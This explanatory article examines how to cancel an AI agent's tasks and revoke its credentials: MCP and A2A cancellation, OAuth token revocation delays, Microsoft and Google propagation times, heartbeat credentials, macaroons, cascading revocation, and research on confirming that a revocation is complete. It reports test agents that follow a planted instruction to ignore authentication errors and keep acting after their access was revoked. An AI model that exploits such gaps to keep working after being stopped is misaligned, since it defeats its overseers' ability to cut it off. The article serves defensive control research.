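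Under the Model Context Protocol, agent software cancels a request to a tool server on the web by closing the connection on which it was awaiting the answer. If the server runs as a local program, the software must send a cancellation message instead. In either case the server "should" stop, but the agent software gets no confirmation that it has. Under the protocol, the software should also ignore any answer that arrives after it cancels. This keeps the software simple, but it could mean discarding the only notice that the action had succeeded.

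Longer jobs are handled differently, as "tasks". Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that tasks had moved from the experimental part of the standard to an optional extension. The server returns a task number, which the agent software uses to check progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a request to cancel, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working afterwards, and may finish normally. The agent software may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request, in which case Ruth's assistant would never receive the outcome.

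In the earlier experimental version, the receiver had to mark a task as cancelled after a valid request but only "should" try to stop the work, according to the programmer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*. A task could therefore be marked as cancelled while it was still running. The current rule gives users less assurance, but it no longer requires a server to report a cancellation that may not have happened.

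Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in 2025, lets one agent pass work to another, as Ruth's assistant might do with the suppliers' quotes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that the server will try to cancel a task but that "success is not guaranteed", because the task may have finished or reached a stage that doesn't allow cancellation.

A2A could hardly guarantee more, because the first agent sees so little of the other agent's work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol assumes the other agent is opaque. The first agent gets a task number and a series of status reports, but can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. It therefore can't find or stop the thread that is sending an email. An abrupt stop could also do damage, for example by interrupting the other agent halfway through moving a set of files.

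Agno, which makes software for building agents, warns in *Cancel Agent Task* that a "canceled" status acknowledges the user's intention and doesn't prove that a running worker has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A service, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. Without updates, Ruth couldn't tell whether the agent had stopped or was still working. If she can't rely on the agent to stop, she can try to revoke the credential it uses.

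## How long does a revoked credential keep working?

When Ruth disconnects the assistant in her account settings, the authorization server records the revocation at once. But the mail service that holds her messages may be a separate system, and the assistant keeps its access until that service starts rejecting the assistant's token. How soon that happens depends mainly on how the service checks tokens.

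### Two ways to check an access token

Some access tokens are self-contained. The authorization server writes the scope and expiry time into the token and signs it. Any resource server with the matching public key can then check the signature and expiry time by itself, which is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. But revocation does not change the token, so the token keeps passing this check until it expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, the service may take up to an hour to react to the deletion of a user's account. Without extra measures, it waits for the current token to expire.

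The other way is to query the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out a standard for this. The resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which checks whether it has expired or been revoked. The reply is "active": true or false. It can also include the scope and expiry time, but it should not give the reason a token is inactive. The token can be a meaningless string that points to a record at the authorization server. If the resource server checks before every call, a revoked token fails at the next call, but each call requires an extra network request.

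The resource server may cache the answer and reuse it for a while to reduce those requests. Richer warns that a revoked token can then keep working until the cached answer is dropped. Caching for longer reduces traffic but lets a revoked token work for longer, so a service with very sensitive data can turn caching off. If the reply includes the token's expiry time, the resource server must not use the cached answer after that time.

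A user usually can't tell which method a service uses, even if its help page says that revocation is immediate. *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, a help page from the search software company Elastic, says that revoking a client ends all its connections immediately and that existing tokens stop working "at the next validation". Both statements are true if the service validates tokens at every call, but the page doesn't specify how often it does.

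### What the revocation standard requires

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), better known as RFC 7009, defines the normal way for an application to give up a token. The application sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it. The main purpose was to clean up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that the standard isn't generally meant to counter token theft and abuse.

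Its rules apply to the authorization server and the application. The server must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. If an application revokes its refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those that came from the same consent. If the application revokes an access token instead, the server doesn't have to revoke the refresh token, so the application may still be able to get a new access token.

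The application must not use the token again after receiving confirmation, but this rule does little to stop a thief who has copied the token. The confirmation also doesn't prove that a token was revoked, because the authorization server sends the same success code when it doesn't recognise the token.

RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt et al.) places no requirements on resource servers and acknowledges that some servers may learn of a revocation later than others. It notes that revoking self-contained tokens immediately would require some communication between the authorization server and the resource server, which had no standard form at the time. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) still lists the lack of notification to resource servers among RFC 7009's shortcomings for agents. The draft would let an operator revoke an agent by its identifier instead of token by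 token, but it specifies only the request to the authorization server and the reply, not how resource servers are notified.

### A worked example

Suppose the authorization server issues the assistant a 60-minute access token at 10:00 and records Ruth's revocation at 10:10. The server also revokes the refresh token, and nobody has used the access token to obtain other tokens. The assistant and its helper together make five calls a second, or 300 a minute.

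If the mail service checks tokens locally, it may accept this one until 11:00:

50 minutes × 60 seconds × 5 calls = 15,000 calls

If it uses introspection and caches each answer for 60 seconds, the worst case is that it received a fresh "active" just before the revocation:

60 seconds × 5 calls = 300 calls

If it uses introspection without a cache, it refuses the next call.

The exposure window starts earlier, when Ruth decides to revoke the credential. Suppose she decided at 10:08 and spent two minutes looking for the right settings page.

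| How the mail service checks | Delay after the revocation is on record | Exposure window | Calls in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally | 50 minutes | 52 minutes | 15,600 |
| Introspection, 60-second cache | Up to 1 minute | Up to 3 minutes | Up to 900 |
| Introspection at every call | None | 2 minutes | 600 |

In the second row, Ruth's search for the page takes up two thirds of the window. A provider that has already cut its cache to a minute would probably gain more by making the button easier to find than by shortening the cache further. With local checking, a button that is easier to find would make little difference.

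The table leaves out two delays. The first is the time before Ruth decided anything, which no revocation method can shorten. If the assistant went wrong at 10:03, it made 1,500 calls in that time. The second is the time a call may take to finish after the mail service has accepted it. An export of the whole mailbox counts as one call, so if it starts a second before the service begins refusing calls, it may run for minutes afterwards.

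Five calls a second is a lot for a single agent that waits for its model between calls, but realistic for a small group. In an experiment described below, five agents together made about four calls a second. The number of calls is a poor measure of harm, since one message with the payroll attached could be worse than 15,000 searches.

### Documented delays at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's authorization server for business accounts, Entra ID, issues access tokens that last an hour by default. To react faster, Microsoft built Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), which became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). With CAE, Microsoft's mail, file and chat services subscribe to security events from Entra ID, such as an administrator revoking a user's sessions. After a revocation, the services refuse the user's old token, even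 if it hasn't expired, and send the application back to Entra ID for a new one.

According to Microsoft's general documentation, *Continuous access evaluation*, the goal is a near real-time response, but delays can reach 15 minutes while events spread. At the rate in the example, an agent could make 4,500 calls in that time. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, although Microsoft has reduced this to two hours for some policy updates. Continuous access evaluation doesn't cover guest accounts.

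For someone in Ruth's position, the list of events matters more than the 15 minutes. The services react when someone deletes or disables an account, changes its password, or turns on multifactor authentication; when an administrator revokes all of a user's refresh tokens; and when Entra ID detects a high risk. They don't react when someone disconnects a single application, so to stop Ruth's assistant this way, an administrator would have to revoke all of her refresh tokens, including those of applications she trusts.

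If an agent signs in under its own identity, an administrator can disable that identity alone. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a version of CAE for such programs, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses its use against programs that look risky. This version works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. The program's developer also has to opt in, and managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud manages, aren't supported.

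A less obvious drawback of CAE is that applications that support it get tokens that last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now trigger revocation before the token expires. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) raises concerns about the longer lifetime. If an event never arrives, the token keeps working until it expires. With a 28-hour token, that could allow about 500,000 calls after Ruth's revocation at 10:10, instead of 15,000.

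Google Cloud documents a delay in permission changes, which can affect even a service that has just validated the agent's token. A company might give an agent its own account and a role that lets it read a database. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* (updated in August 2026) estimates that removing the role typically takes two minutes to have effect everywhere, and potentially seven minutes or longer. If the agent has the role through a group, removing it from the group typically takes several minutes to have effect, and potentially hours or longer. Removing a member is also generally slower than adding one. An administrator may therefore be able to cut off an agent faster if its role was granted directly.

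Google lets permission checks run on slightly old data. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that decides who may see what in Google Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of other applications. At the time, it held more than two trillion permission records, with copies in over 30 places around the world, and handled more than ten million requests a second. If every check had to use the latest permissions, data centres on different continents would have to synchronise before each answer, which would be slow, and a distant fault could block everyone. Zanzibar therefore answers most checks from a nearby copy. Checks that can use data ten seconds old are about a hundred times more common than those that need fresher data.

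Zanzibar does prevent the worst consequence, which its designers call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Ruth's team has shared a folder with an agent's account. Ruth removes the agent, then asks a colleague to put the salary file in the folder. If the system checked an old copy of the permissions, the agent could read a file added after its removal. To prevent this, the application gets a timestamp from Zanzibar whenever someone changes a document and stores the timestamp with the new content. Later checks on that content must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp.

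This doesn't protect the older files in the folder in the same way, so the agent might still read one for a short time after Ruth removes the agent's access. That is usually harmless, since the agent could have read the same file a minute earlier. The delay matters more if Ruth removed the agent because it was copying the whole folder.

### Shorter lifetimes and pushed events

The simplest remedy is to shorten the token's lifetime. If tokens last five minutes, a mail service that checks them locally can accept a revoked one for at most five minutes, or 1,500 calls in the example. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggested this in 2013. But the assistant has to fetch a new token twelve times as often, and if the authorization server is down for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it stops. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes before settling on CAE, and found that they made its services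 less reliable for users without eliminating the risk.

Pushed events, as in CAE, avoid most of that traffic because the authorization server sends a message only when something changes. Two OpenID standards let different companies send each other these events. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system passes security events to another, either by pushing them or by letting the receiver collect them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves, such as "session revoked".

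A resource server that has received no event can't tell whether nothing has been revoked or the event got lost. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) showed in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that even an acknowledgement from the receiver may not mean the revocation has taken effect. They built a system with eight gateways, programs that pass an agent's tool calls on to a file store and a database. Each gateway kept its own copy of the agent's permissions. An authorization server sent signed revocation events to two receivers, each of which had to pass them on to four gateways.

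The researchers then blocked the path between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still accepted the event, stored it and reported success, but the event did not reach its four gateways. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second deployment on separate machines. Once the researchers restored the path, the gateways let no further calls through.

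The 50% failure rate doesn't show how often such faults happen, because the researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to the gateways they cut off. The experiment does show that a revocation can be "delivered" and "stored" while the agent keeps working. Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment with a live agent that used an older OpenAI model and chose its own actions. When the revocation was delivered normally, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted afterwards. When the delivery path was blocked, 344 calls went through and made 145 changes. The researchers conclude that an operator should call a revocation complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and no forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period.

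*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes revoking access on the agent's side as well, using short-lived access tokens that work only with a private key in secure hardware. The component that holds the key subscribes to Shared Signals and destroys the key when a revocation arrives. In principle this makes even an unexpired token useless, whether or not the resource server has received the revocation, but the revocation still has to reach the component that holds the key.

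A company that discovers a break-in may want to cut off all access at once. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard from February, would let a security tool or a company's sign-in service instruct an authorization server to revoke all of one user's tokens. The server must revoke the refresh tokens and make the user sign in again. The draft recommends that it also invalidate the access tokens but does not require this, because it may not be feasible if they are self-contained.

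A success reply under the draft means that revocation has begun. A caller can learn that it has finished through a Shared Signals event, but support for this is optional. Liu and colleagues point out that the event covers only the authorization server's own work and doesn't require confirmation from the services that accept the tokens. Using this method to stop a single assistant would also log Ruth out everywhere. Parecki warns that an attacker who could send revocation requests could lock people out of their accounts.

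### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

With all of these methods except short lifetimes, the news of a revocation has to get from one computer to another. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, turns this around, so that a credential fails unless somebody keeps renewing it. The design is for a parent agent that starts many workers:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message that contains the current time period. This is the heartbeat.
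2. A worker attaches the latest heartbeat, along with its own signature, to each request.
3. The resource server checks both signatures using keys it already has, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

To stop the workers, the operator stops the parent. No message has to reach the workers or the resource server, and the longest possible delay follows from the settings:

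longest delay = maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

With the recommended settings, this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds plus any clock error, or about 200 calls in the example. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

In a test with five live agents and a faster heartbeat, Deochake shut down the parent while the workers were making tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, after which no more succeeded. In another test, a worker received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It followed the instruction and tried ten more calls, but the server refused them all.

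Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that figure compares 40 seconds with the full hour of a token that nobody can revoke early. The improvement over a five-minute credential is 7.5-fold. A resource server that uses introspection at every call would refuse a revoked token sooner than it would with heartbeats or five-minute credentials, as long as it could reach the authorization server. The main advantage of heartbeats is that the resource server doesn't need that connection.

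The server needs an accurate clock. When Deochake set the clock 30 seconds slow, the server accepted old heartbeats for 70 seconds. A fast clock makes the server refuse valid requests, and so do lost heartbeats. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, the server refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when the maximum heartbeat age was 30 seconds, and 1.11% when it was ten seconds. Shortening the exposure window therefore interrupted more work.

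A heartbeat also shows only that the parent is running. A hijacked parent keeps sending heartbeats until someone notices and shuts it down. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until the resource servers receive a message over the network telling them to stop trusting that key. Every resource server also has to add the heartbeat check, so Ruth can't use heartbeats with a mail service that doesn't support them.

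### When the server is cut off

Suppose a network fault cuts the mail service off from the authorization server, and a request arrives with a token that was valid a minute ago. If the mail service accepts the request, it may be acting on authority that Ruth has just withdrawn, but if it refuses, it may be blocking someone whose authority is still good. The mail service has no information that distinguishes the two cases, so better software can't tell them apart. Liu and colleagues describe this as an impossibility, because no protocol can get information to a gateway while it is unreachable.

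Web browsers have long had the same problem. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site, and a browser can check it locally, much like a self-contained token. If someone steals the key, the certificate's issuer can revoke it, but then has to inform browsers, either by publishing a list of revoked certificates or by answering queries about individual ones through a protocol called OCSP. Deochake puts the resulting delay at hours to days. Many browsers loaded the page if an OCSP query got no answer, because otherwise a fault at the issuer would have made working websites unreachable. An attacker who could block the query could therefore keep using the revoked certificate. Certificates that expire quickly avoid the query, but somebody has to keep renewing them.

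The usual compromise is a lease, which Gray and Cheriton proposed in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. A lease gives its holder a right for a fixed period, during which the holder can rely on it without checking, and then the holder has to renew it. Cached introspection answers and five-minute tokens work in much the same way. Deochake presents heartbeats as a development of the idea.

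A lease limits how long old authority can last, but someone has to choose its length. Imagine that the connection fails for ten minutes, just after the mail service has renewed its leases and just before Ruth revokes the assistant's access:

- With a one-minute lease, the assistant can make up to 300 more calls. The mail service then refuses every agent for nine minutes, including those doing legitimate work for Ruth's colleagues.
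- With a 15-minute lease, nobody's work is interrupted, but the assistant can make up to 3,000 more calls before the connection returns.

With a zero-length lease, every call would require a query. The assistant would lose access immediately, but everyone else would also lose access for the full ten minutes.

This choice also applies to heartbeats. They let the resource server enforce a revocation while it is cut off from the authorization server, but they depend instead on the connection between the parent and its workers. If that connection fails, the workers' heartbeats go stale and the server refuses legitimate requests. Deochake acknowledges that the server can't distinguish this failure from a revocation.

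Some designers accept interruptions to an agent's work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a system that refuses or defers an action until it has current evidence that the agent is still authorized. Their safety proof holds however long a network fault lasts, provided that every protected action passes through the check, but they can't guarantee when work will resume.

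That rule makes sense for payments but is irritating for looking up a free hour in a calendar, and a service can treat the two differently. Zanzibar, for example, checks every change to a document against the latest permissions, which is slower, but lets most reads use permissions that are slightly out of date.

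## What happens to authority an agent has passed to other agents?

The worked example assumed that nobody had used the assistant's access token to obtain other tokens. But an agent that delegates work usually has to delegate some authority with it. Ruth's assistant started a helper to go through the suppliers' quotes, and the helper can't open them without a credential. If the assistant handed over its own token, the helper would also have access to Ruth's mail and calendar. The assistant might instead exchange that token at the authorization server for a second one that covers only the quotes. The second token has its own expiry time, and a shared drive that checks tokens locally will accept it without looking up the first.

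Authority can also survive in forms other than tokens. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise it, such as a queued message, a timer or a reservation. By the time Ruth revokes the assistant's token, the assistant could have left several carriers behind:

| Carrier | How it could still act for Ruth |
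|---|---|
| The helper's token | The drive accepts it until it expires or somebody revokes it too |
| A job in a mail provider's queue | The provider checked the assistant's token when it accepted the job, and may not check again when it sends the message |
| A task scheduled for Thursday at 8:00 | The timer starts new work long after the assistant has stopped |
| A callback that notifies the helper whenever a quote changes | Each change sets the helper to work again |
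| A provisional room reservation | The booking service may confirm it without asking for the token again |

The assistant doesn't have to be running for any of this to happen.

An authorization server could revoke the helper's token along with the assistant's if it issued both and kept a record of the connection. But the OAuth revocation standard deals with individual tokens. Chen and Su identify this as one of the standard's gaps: sub-agents' tokens stay valid after somebody revokes the agent above them. The queued job, the timer and the reservation may be in other companies' systems, in which case the authorization server has no record of them.

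### Macaroons and Biscuits

Some tokens let their holder make a narrower copy without contacting the service that issued them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced one such design, mainly from Google. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. If Ruth's shared drive used macaroons, the assistant could make one for its helper like this:

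1. The drive picks a random identifier and computes code 0 = HMAC(the drive's secret key, identifier). It gives the assistant the identifier and code 0.
2. The assistant adds a restriction, known as a caveat, and computes code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "folder = quotes").
3. It adds another caveat and computes code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "operation = read").
4. It gives the helper the identifier, both caveats and code 2, but not the earlier codes.
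5. When the helper uses the macaroon, the drive repeats the whole calculation from its secret key. It accepts the request if the result matches code 2 and the request satisfies both caveats.

The helper can add a third caveat and pass the result to another agent. It can't remove the second caveat, because it doesn't have code 1. In Birgisson and colleagues' Python version, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds. At that speed a program could make about 18,000 copies a second, and the drive would have no record of a copy until somebody used it.

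Biscuit is a newer token that, like a macaroon, lets its holder add restrictions offline. Any service that knows the issuer's public key can check a Biscuit, but only the issuing service can check a macaroon. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a specification, libraries in several programming languages, and a progress review in July 2026.

Both designs are useful for delegation because the assistant can give its helper much less authority than it has. But they make revocation harder because the issuer has no list of the copies. According to Biscuit's documentation, the format doesn't handle revocation. Its tokens have expiry dates, but revoking one early requires a record kept elsewhere.

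Birgisson and colleagues are more optimistic and write that macaroons "excel" at the common methods of revocation. In the simplest method, the drive stores a separate secret key for each original macaroon and deletes the key when Ruth revokes that macaroon. Every descendant then fails, including copies the drive has never seen. But the drive has to maintain a database of keys, and this method can't stop the helper without also stopping the assistant. MDWiki's *Macaroons (computer science)* notes that implementers have to choose between this method and a list of blocked macaroons. A block list is more precise, but somebody has to know which macaroon to put on it.

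A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that Ruth hasn't signed out. This suits delegation well because nobody can remove a caveat. If the drive puts this one in the original macaroon, every copy carries it, and all of them stop working once Ruth signs out and the last proof expires. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a person who uses one login service for several unrelated websites and signs out of them all at once. They recommend that such proofs be very short-lived, so every agent in the chain needs a steady supply of new ones.

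So the two projects disagree less than they seem to, because neither token shows whether it has been revoked, and both need either an expiry time or an outside record. Macaroons just have a convenient place to put that requirement.

### Forwarding requests instead of copying tokens

The assistant could also keep its token to itself and relay the helper's requests to the drive, then stop relaying them to cut the helper off. This is revocable forwarding, which Redell and later Miller, Yee and Shapiro described for capability systems, where programs hold the permission-carrying objects that Hardy recommended. If the helper brings in another agent, that agent can reach the drive only through the same relay, so stopping the relay cuts off both.

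Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons partly to avoid such relays, which add delay and overhead, hide the real requester from the service, and require everyone to trust the relay. That trust is a serious issue with an AI agent, because if the relay is part of the assistant, whoever hijacks the assistant also controls whether access can be cut off. Anthropic's GitHub proxy avoids this problem by running outside the agent's sandbox. However, no relay can recall a job that a provider has already accepted.

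A third option is for the drive to issue the helper's token itself. The drive then has a record of the token and can revoke it, but the assistant has to contact the drive every time it delegates.

### Cascading revocation

When Ruth revokes the assistant, she probably wants the helper to lose access as well. "Revoke" could also mean other things, and Hagström and colleagues had published a classification of the possibilities by 2001. In the OAuth draft by Chen and Su, the operator chooses by sending the authorization server the agent's identifier, a reason and a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 revokes only that agent, and −1 revokes all its descendants as well. The operator can also suspend the agent for a set time or remove only some of its scopes.

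The server's reply gives much more detail than RFC 7009's, which is only a success code. The draft's sample reply lists one agent revoked directly, three more revoked by cascade, and 15 tokens revoked in total, and it has a place to list failures. The sample error message is less helpful because it covers both agents that don't exist and agents already revoked.

The draft doesn't explain how the server would know which agents descend from which. If Ruth's assistant gave its helper a macaroon, or started the helper at another company, the server might have no record of it. A cascade could then report complete success without affecting the helper.

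Chen and Su report no tests, and the draft's security section contains only "TBD". According to its listing, last updated on 27 April 2026, they submitted it as individuals, outside any formal publication stream. It was due to expire on 29 October 2026. DAAP, an August 2026 draft from IETF (2026), expires on 3 March 2027. It also addresses agents that start other agents, but argues that they do not justify replacing OAuth. It proposes stricter rules for using OAuth that make the user, the acting software and its key explicit.

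A cascade may also miss an agent that is offline. In their work on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang describe a descendant that comes back after its ancestor has lost its authority and presents a stored permission. They propose checking an agent's entire line of descent at every protected action, so that a returning agent is refused at the first one it attempts, however late it returns. An agent that copies itself could also exceed its limits. If it is allowed to spend 100 units, two copies could each respect that limit but together spend 200. In Zhu and Wang's design, the copies must divide what remains of the original's budget, and restoring an old version of an agent doesn't restore its former authority.

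### VERA and the agents with two sources of authority

Cascades can also revoke too much. Suppose everyone at Ruth's company shares one quotes agent. Ruth's assistant and the assistant of Omar, the purchasing manager, have each delegated shared-drive access to the quotes agent, which has passed some of its access to a currency agent. If Ruth withdraws her assistant's delegation, a full cascade cuts off the quotes agent and the currency agent, and Omar's work stops too.

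Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose to revoke a single delegation instead of an agent and everything below it. Their rule is:

agents that lose access = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

G is the network of delegations, and e is the withdrawn delegation. Reach(G) is the set of agents connected to an original source of authority by at least one unbroken path. In the example, both agents are in this set before Ruth's withdrawal and remain in it afterwards because an unbroken path still connects them to Omar. The difference between the two sets is empty, so neither agent loses access. If Omar's assistant later withdraws its delegation, both agents lose access.

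When Ruth and Omar withdraw at the same moment, the correct method is to remove both delegations first and then calculate once who loses access. If the system calculates the two withdrawals separately, neither calculation removes anyone's access, because each still counts the other delegation. Combining those results leaves both agents with access that nobody has authorized. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 trials on random networks, combining separate results left at least one agent with access it should have lost.

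VERA also has to work between companies without a central database. The delegating company signs each delegation, and the company that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. A service can use these lists to check a revocation itself. The lists prevent a dishonest operator from hiding Omar's delegation to make it look as if the quotes agent should lose access.

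The main test used LangGraph, one of the frameworks in which Khan found faulty stop controls. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded 2,000 delegations. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals and compared VERA with simpler methods:

- VERA gave the right result every time.
- A full cascade was right in 35.7% of cases. In all 320 cases selected because a shared agent had another valid source of authority, it revoked that agent anyway.
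- A cascade limited to one company's records was right in 49.0% of cases. It left some access in place in all 880 cases where the effects should have crossed into another company.

VERA's perfect score is expected, because the researchers used its own formula to define the right result. The figures for the other methods are more informative, though they depend on workflows that the researchers designed. Some outside evidence suggests that sharing is common. The researchers found 47 workflow graphs in 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of them had a step with more than one parent. Those graphs show how control passes between steps, which isn't quite the same as who authorized whom.

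Computing time doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In a network of 2,000 agents, working out which agents lose access took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took just under half a second. A service would do this when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call.

More importantly, VERA's rule may not match what the user wants. It assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so a company that requires two managers to approve would need a different formula. And if Ruth withdraws her delegation because somebody has hijacked the quotes agent, she won't want Omar's delegation to keep it running. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking the whole agent is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key. VERA is a research prototype and doesn't cover how revocations reach the services that have to enforce them.

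### When is a revocation complete?

Two of VERA's authors took up that problem in October 2026, in the paper on tool gateways. In their experiment, 112 of 225 calls went through after a receiver had stored the revocation but failed to pass it on. The paper divides the process into six stages:

- C0: The authorization server records the revocation.
- C1: It queues a signed notice.
- C2: A receiver acknowledges the notice.
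- C3: The receiver checks and stores it.
- C4: Every gateway starts refusing the old authority and confirms this.
- C5: No forbidden action takes effect through any gateway during a set observation period.

An operator who sees only the first four stages (C0 to C3) can't know whether the revocation worked. Liu and colleagues prove this by comparing two runs that look identical through C3. In one, all the gateways refuse the agent's calls. In the other, one gateway never receives the revocation notice and lets a call through. Any rule based only on C0 to C3 must give the same answer for both runs, so it can't be right about both.

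Their monitor therefore needs a list of gateways, a list of expected calls and an observation period, all fixed in advance. It reports that the revocation is complete within those limits or partial, that the evidence is insufficient, or that a violation has occurred. If a gateway confirms late, the monitor updates the stage but doesn't withdraw the violation.

The monitor gave the expected result in all 14 prepared fault cases. Eight of these tested whether a revocation was complete, and it was complete in only one. A rule that accepts C3 as completion wrongly classified the other seven as complete, and a rule that accepts C4 misclassified five of them. The cases were designed to test the monitor, so the counts illustrate possible mistakes but don't show how often real systems make them.

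The underlying gap reappeared when the researchers replaced their own gateway check with OPA, an independent policy engine, and 112 of 225 calls again went through. In the test with a live agent, the agent made real unauthorized changes, but it completed only 4 of 60 task runs successfully, so the test is weaker evidence about ordinary work.

Sending the notice by a second route may not fix a missed delivery, because once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, the authorization server treats it as delivered and won't offer it again when the receiver checks for notices. Liu and colleagues suggest starting repairs when a gateway's confirmation is missing. In a simulation where 20% of gateways missed their notices, an independent repair route reduced wrongly accepted calls to 0.9 per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a log instead. When half the gateways missed their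 notices, the repair route exceeded the researchers' message limit.

Liu and colleagues presented this as a paper for a conference in Hong Kong that ended on 2 December 2026, not as a draft standard. Their verdict covers only the listed gateways and calls. It wouldn't cover the job Ruth's assistant left in a mail provider's queue if that provider isn't behind one of those gateways.

### Tracing everything that depends on one user's authority

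In their September 2026 paper, Zhu and Wang also try to cover the queued jobs and reservations. Their central example is a worker that serves two users, such as Ruth and Omar. Acting for Ruth, the worker has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. Ruth's software then requests that the task stop, receives a success reply, revokes her token and sees the local process exit. All three reports are accurate, but the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can use it to turn the reservation into a purchase.

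Shutting down the worker would interrupt Omar's job. Leaving it running could be worse, because it might keep acting on Ruth's old authority while Omar's makes it look legitimate. Zhu and Wang want to establish that Ruth's authority can no longer cause anything new, while Omar's continues. They call this "root-scoped quiescence", where a root is an original grant of authority, such as Ruth's, and quiescence means that nothing further can happen under it.

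Each grant has a version number. To withdraw version 1 of Ruth's grant, the system that issues authority makes a single permanent entry, called the cut. From then on, nobody can use version 1 to create a new token or delegate to another agent. The version number moves to 2, but nobody gets new authority until Ruth grants it. The cut also fixes a list of the services involved and of all the messages already sent under version 1.

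The cut doesn't stop a token or job that already exists. A booking service that hasn't heard of it will keep accepting requests.

**The barriers.** Each service therefore installs a barrier of its own, at the point where it decides whether an action may take effect. For the booking service, the order of events might be:

- 10:10:00. Ruth's grant is cut.
- 10:10:02. The booking service accepts a request made under the old grant.
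- 10:10:03. It learns of the cut and installs its barrier.
- 10:10:04. It refuses another request made under the old grant.

The protocol doesn't treat the request at 10:10:02 as an error. The service has to issue a signed receipt showing that the request came before the barrier and can't lead to any further action. The service compares only the order of its own events, so companies don't have to synchronise their clocks. But the protocol doesn't limit how long a service may take to install its barrier. Ruth could learn when her exposure window had closed at each service, but the protocol doesn't guarantee a shorter one.

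Omar's work also requires the system to record, for every job, which combinations of grants would be sufficient and which one the job is using. If either Ruth's grant or Omar's would be enough alone, the worker can switch from hers to his. The switch requires a new authorization check and must leave the job unchanged, with no wider effects. Any helper working on the job must switch separately or be included in the same switch. If the job requires both grants, it can't continue without Ruth's.

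**Messages in transit.** Suppose the mail provider reports that it has nothing left to send, and the booking service reports that nothing is waiting. A moment later, the mail provider sends the booking service a message. Both reports were true when made, but neither includes the work now under way.

To prevent this, every message between services has a unique number. The sender records each message before the cut, and each recorded message must end in one of three ways: the receiver accepts it into a known job, a barrier refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The system matches individual messages rather than totals, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out and make the count look correct.

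**The verdict.** A separate program checks all the signed evidence and gives one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: every service has its barrier, every job and message is accounted for, and the old grant can't cause another protected action.
- Not quiescent: the evidence shows a specific problem, such as a job that is still open.
- Indeterminate: there is no proven problem, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

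If the booking service has an open job and the mail provider doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one open job is enough to rule out quiescence. A missing answer never counts as success, however long the wait. A "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that Ruth's task was finished or its effects undone. It also doesn't mean that the worker has stopped, since it may still be working for Omar.

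### How far the tests support the guarantee

Zhu and Wang built a working version and tried it on 17 prepared cases. In the most important ones, a separate process reported that it had scheduled an action, and the controller intervened. The process acknowledged a request to cancel, then tried to carry out the action.

| Intervention | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
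| Cut, without a barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and barrier | 0 of 2 |
| Cut and barrier, then a restart | 0 of 1 |
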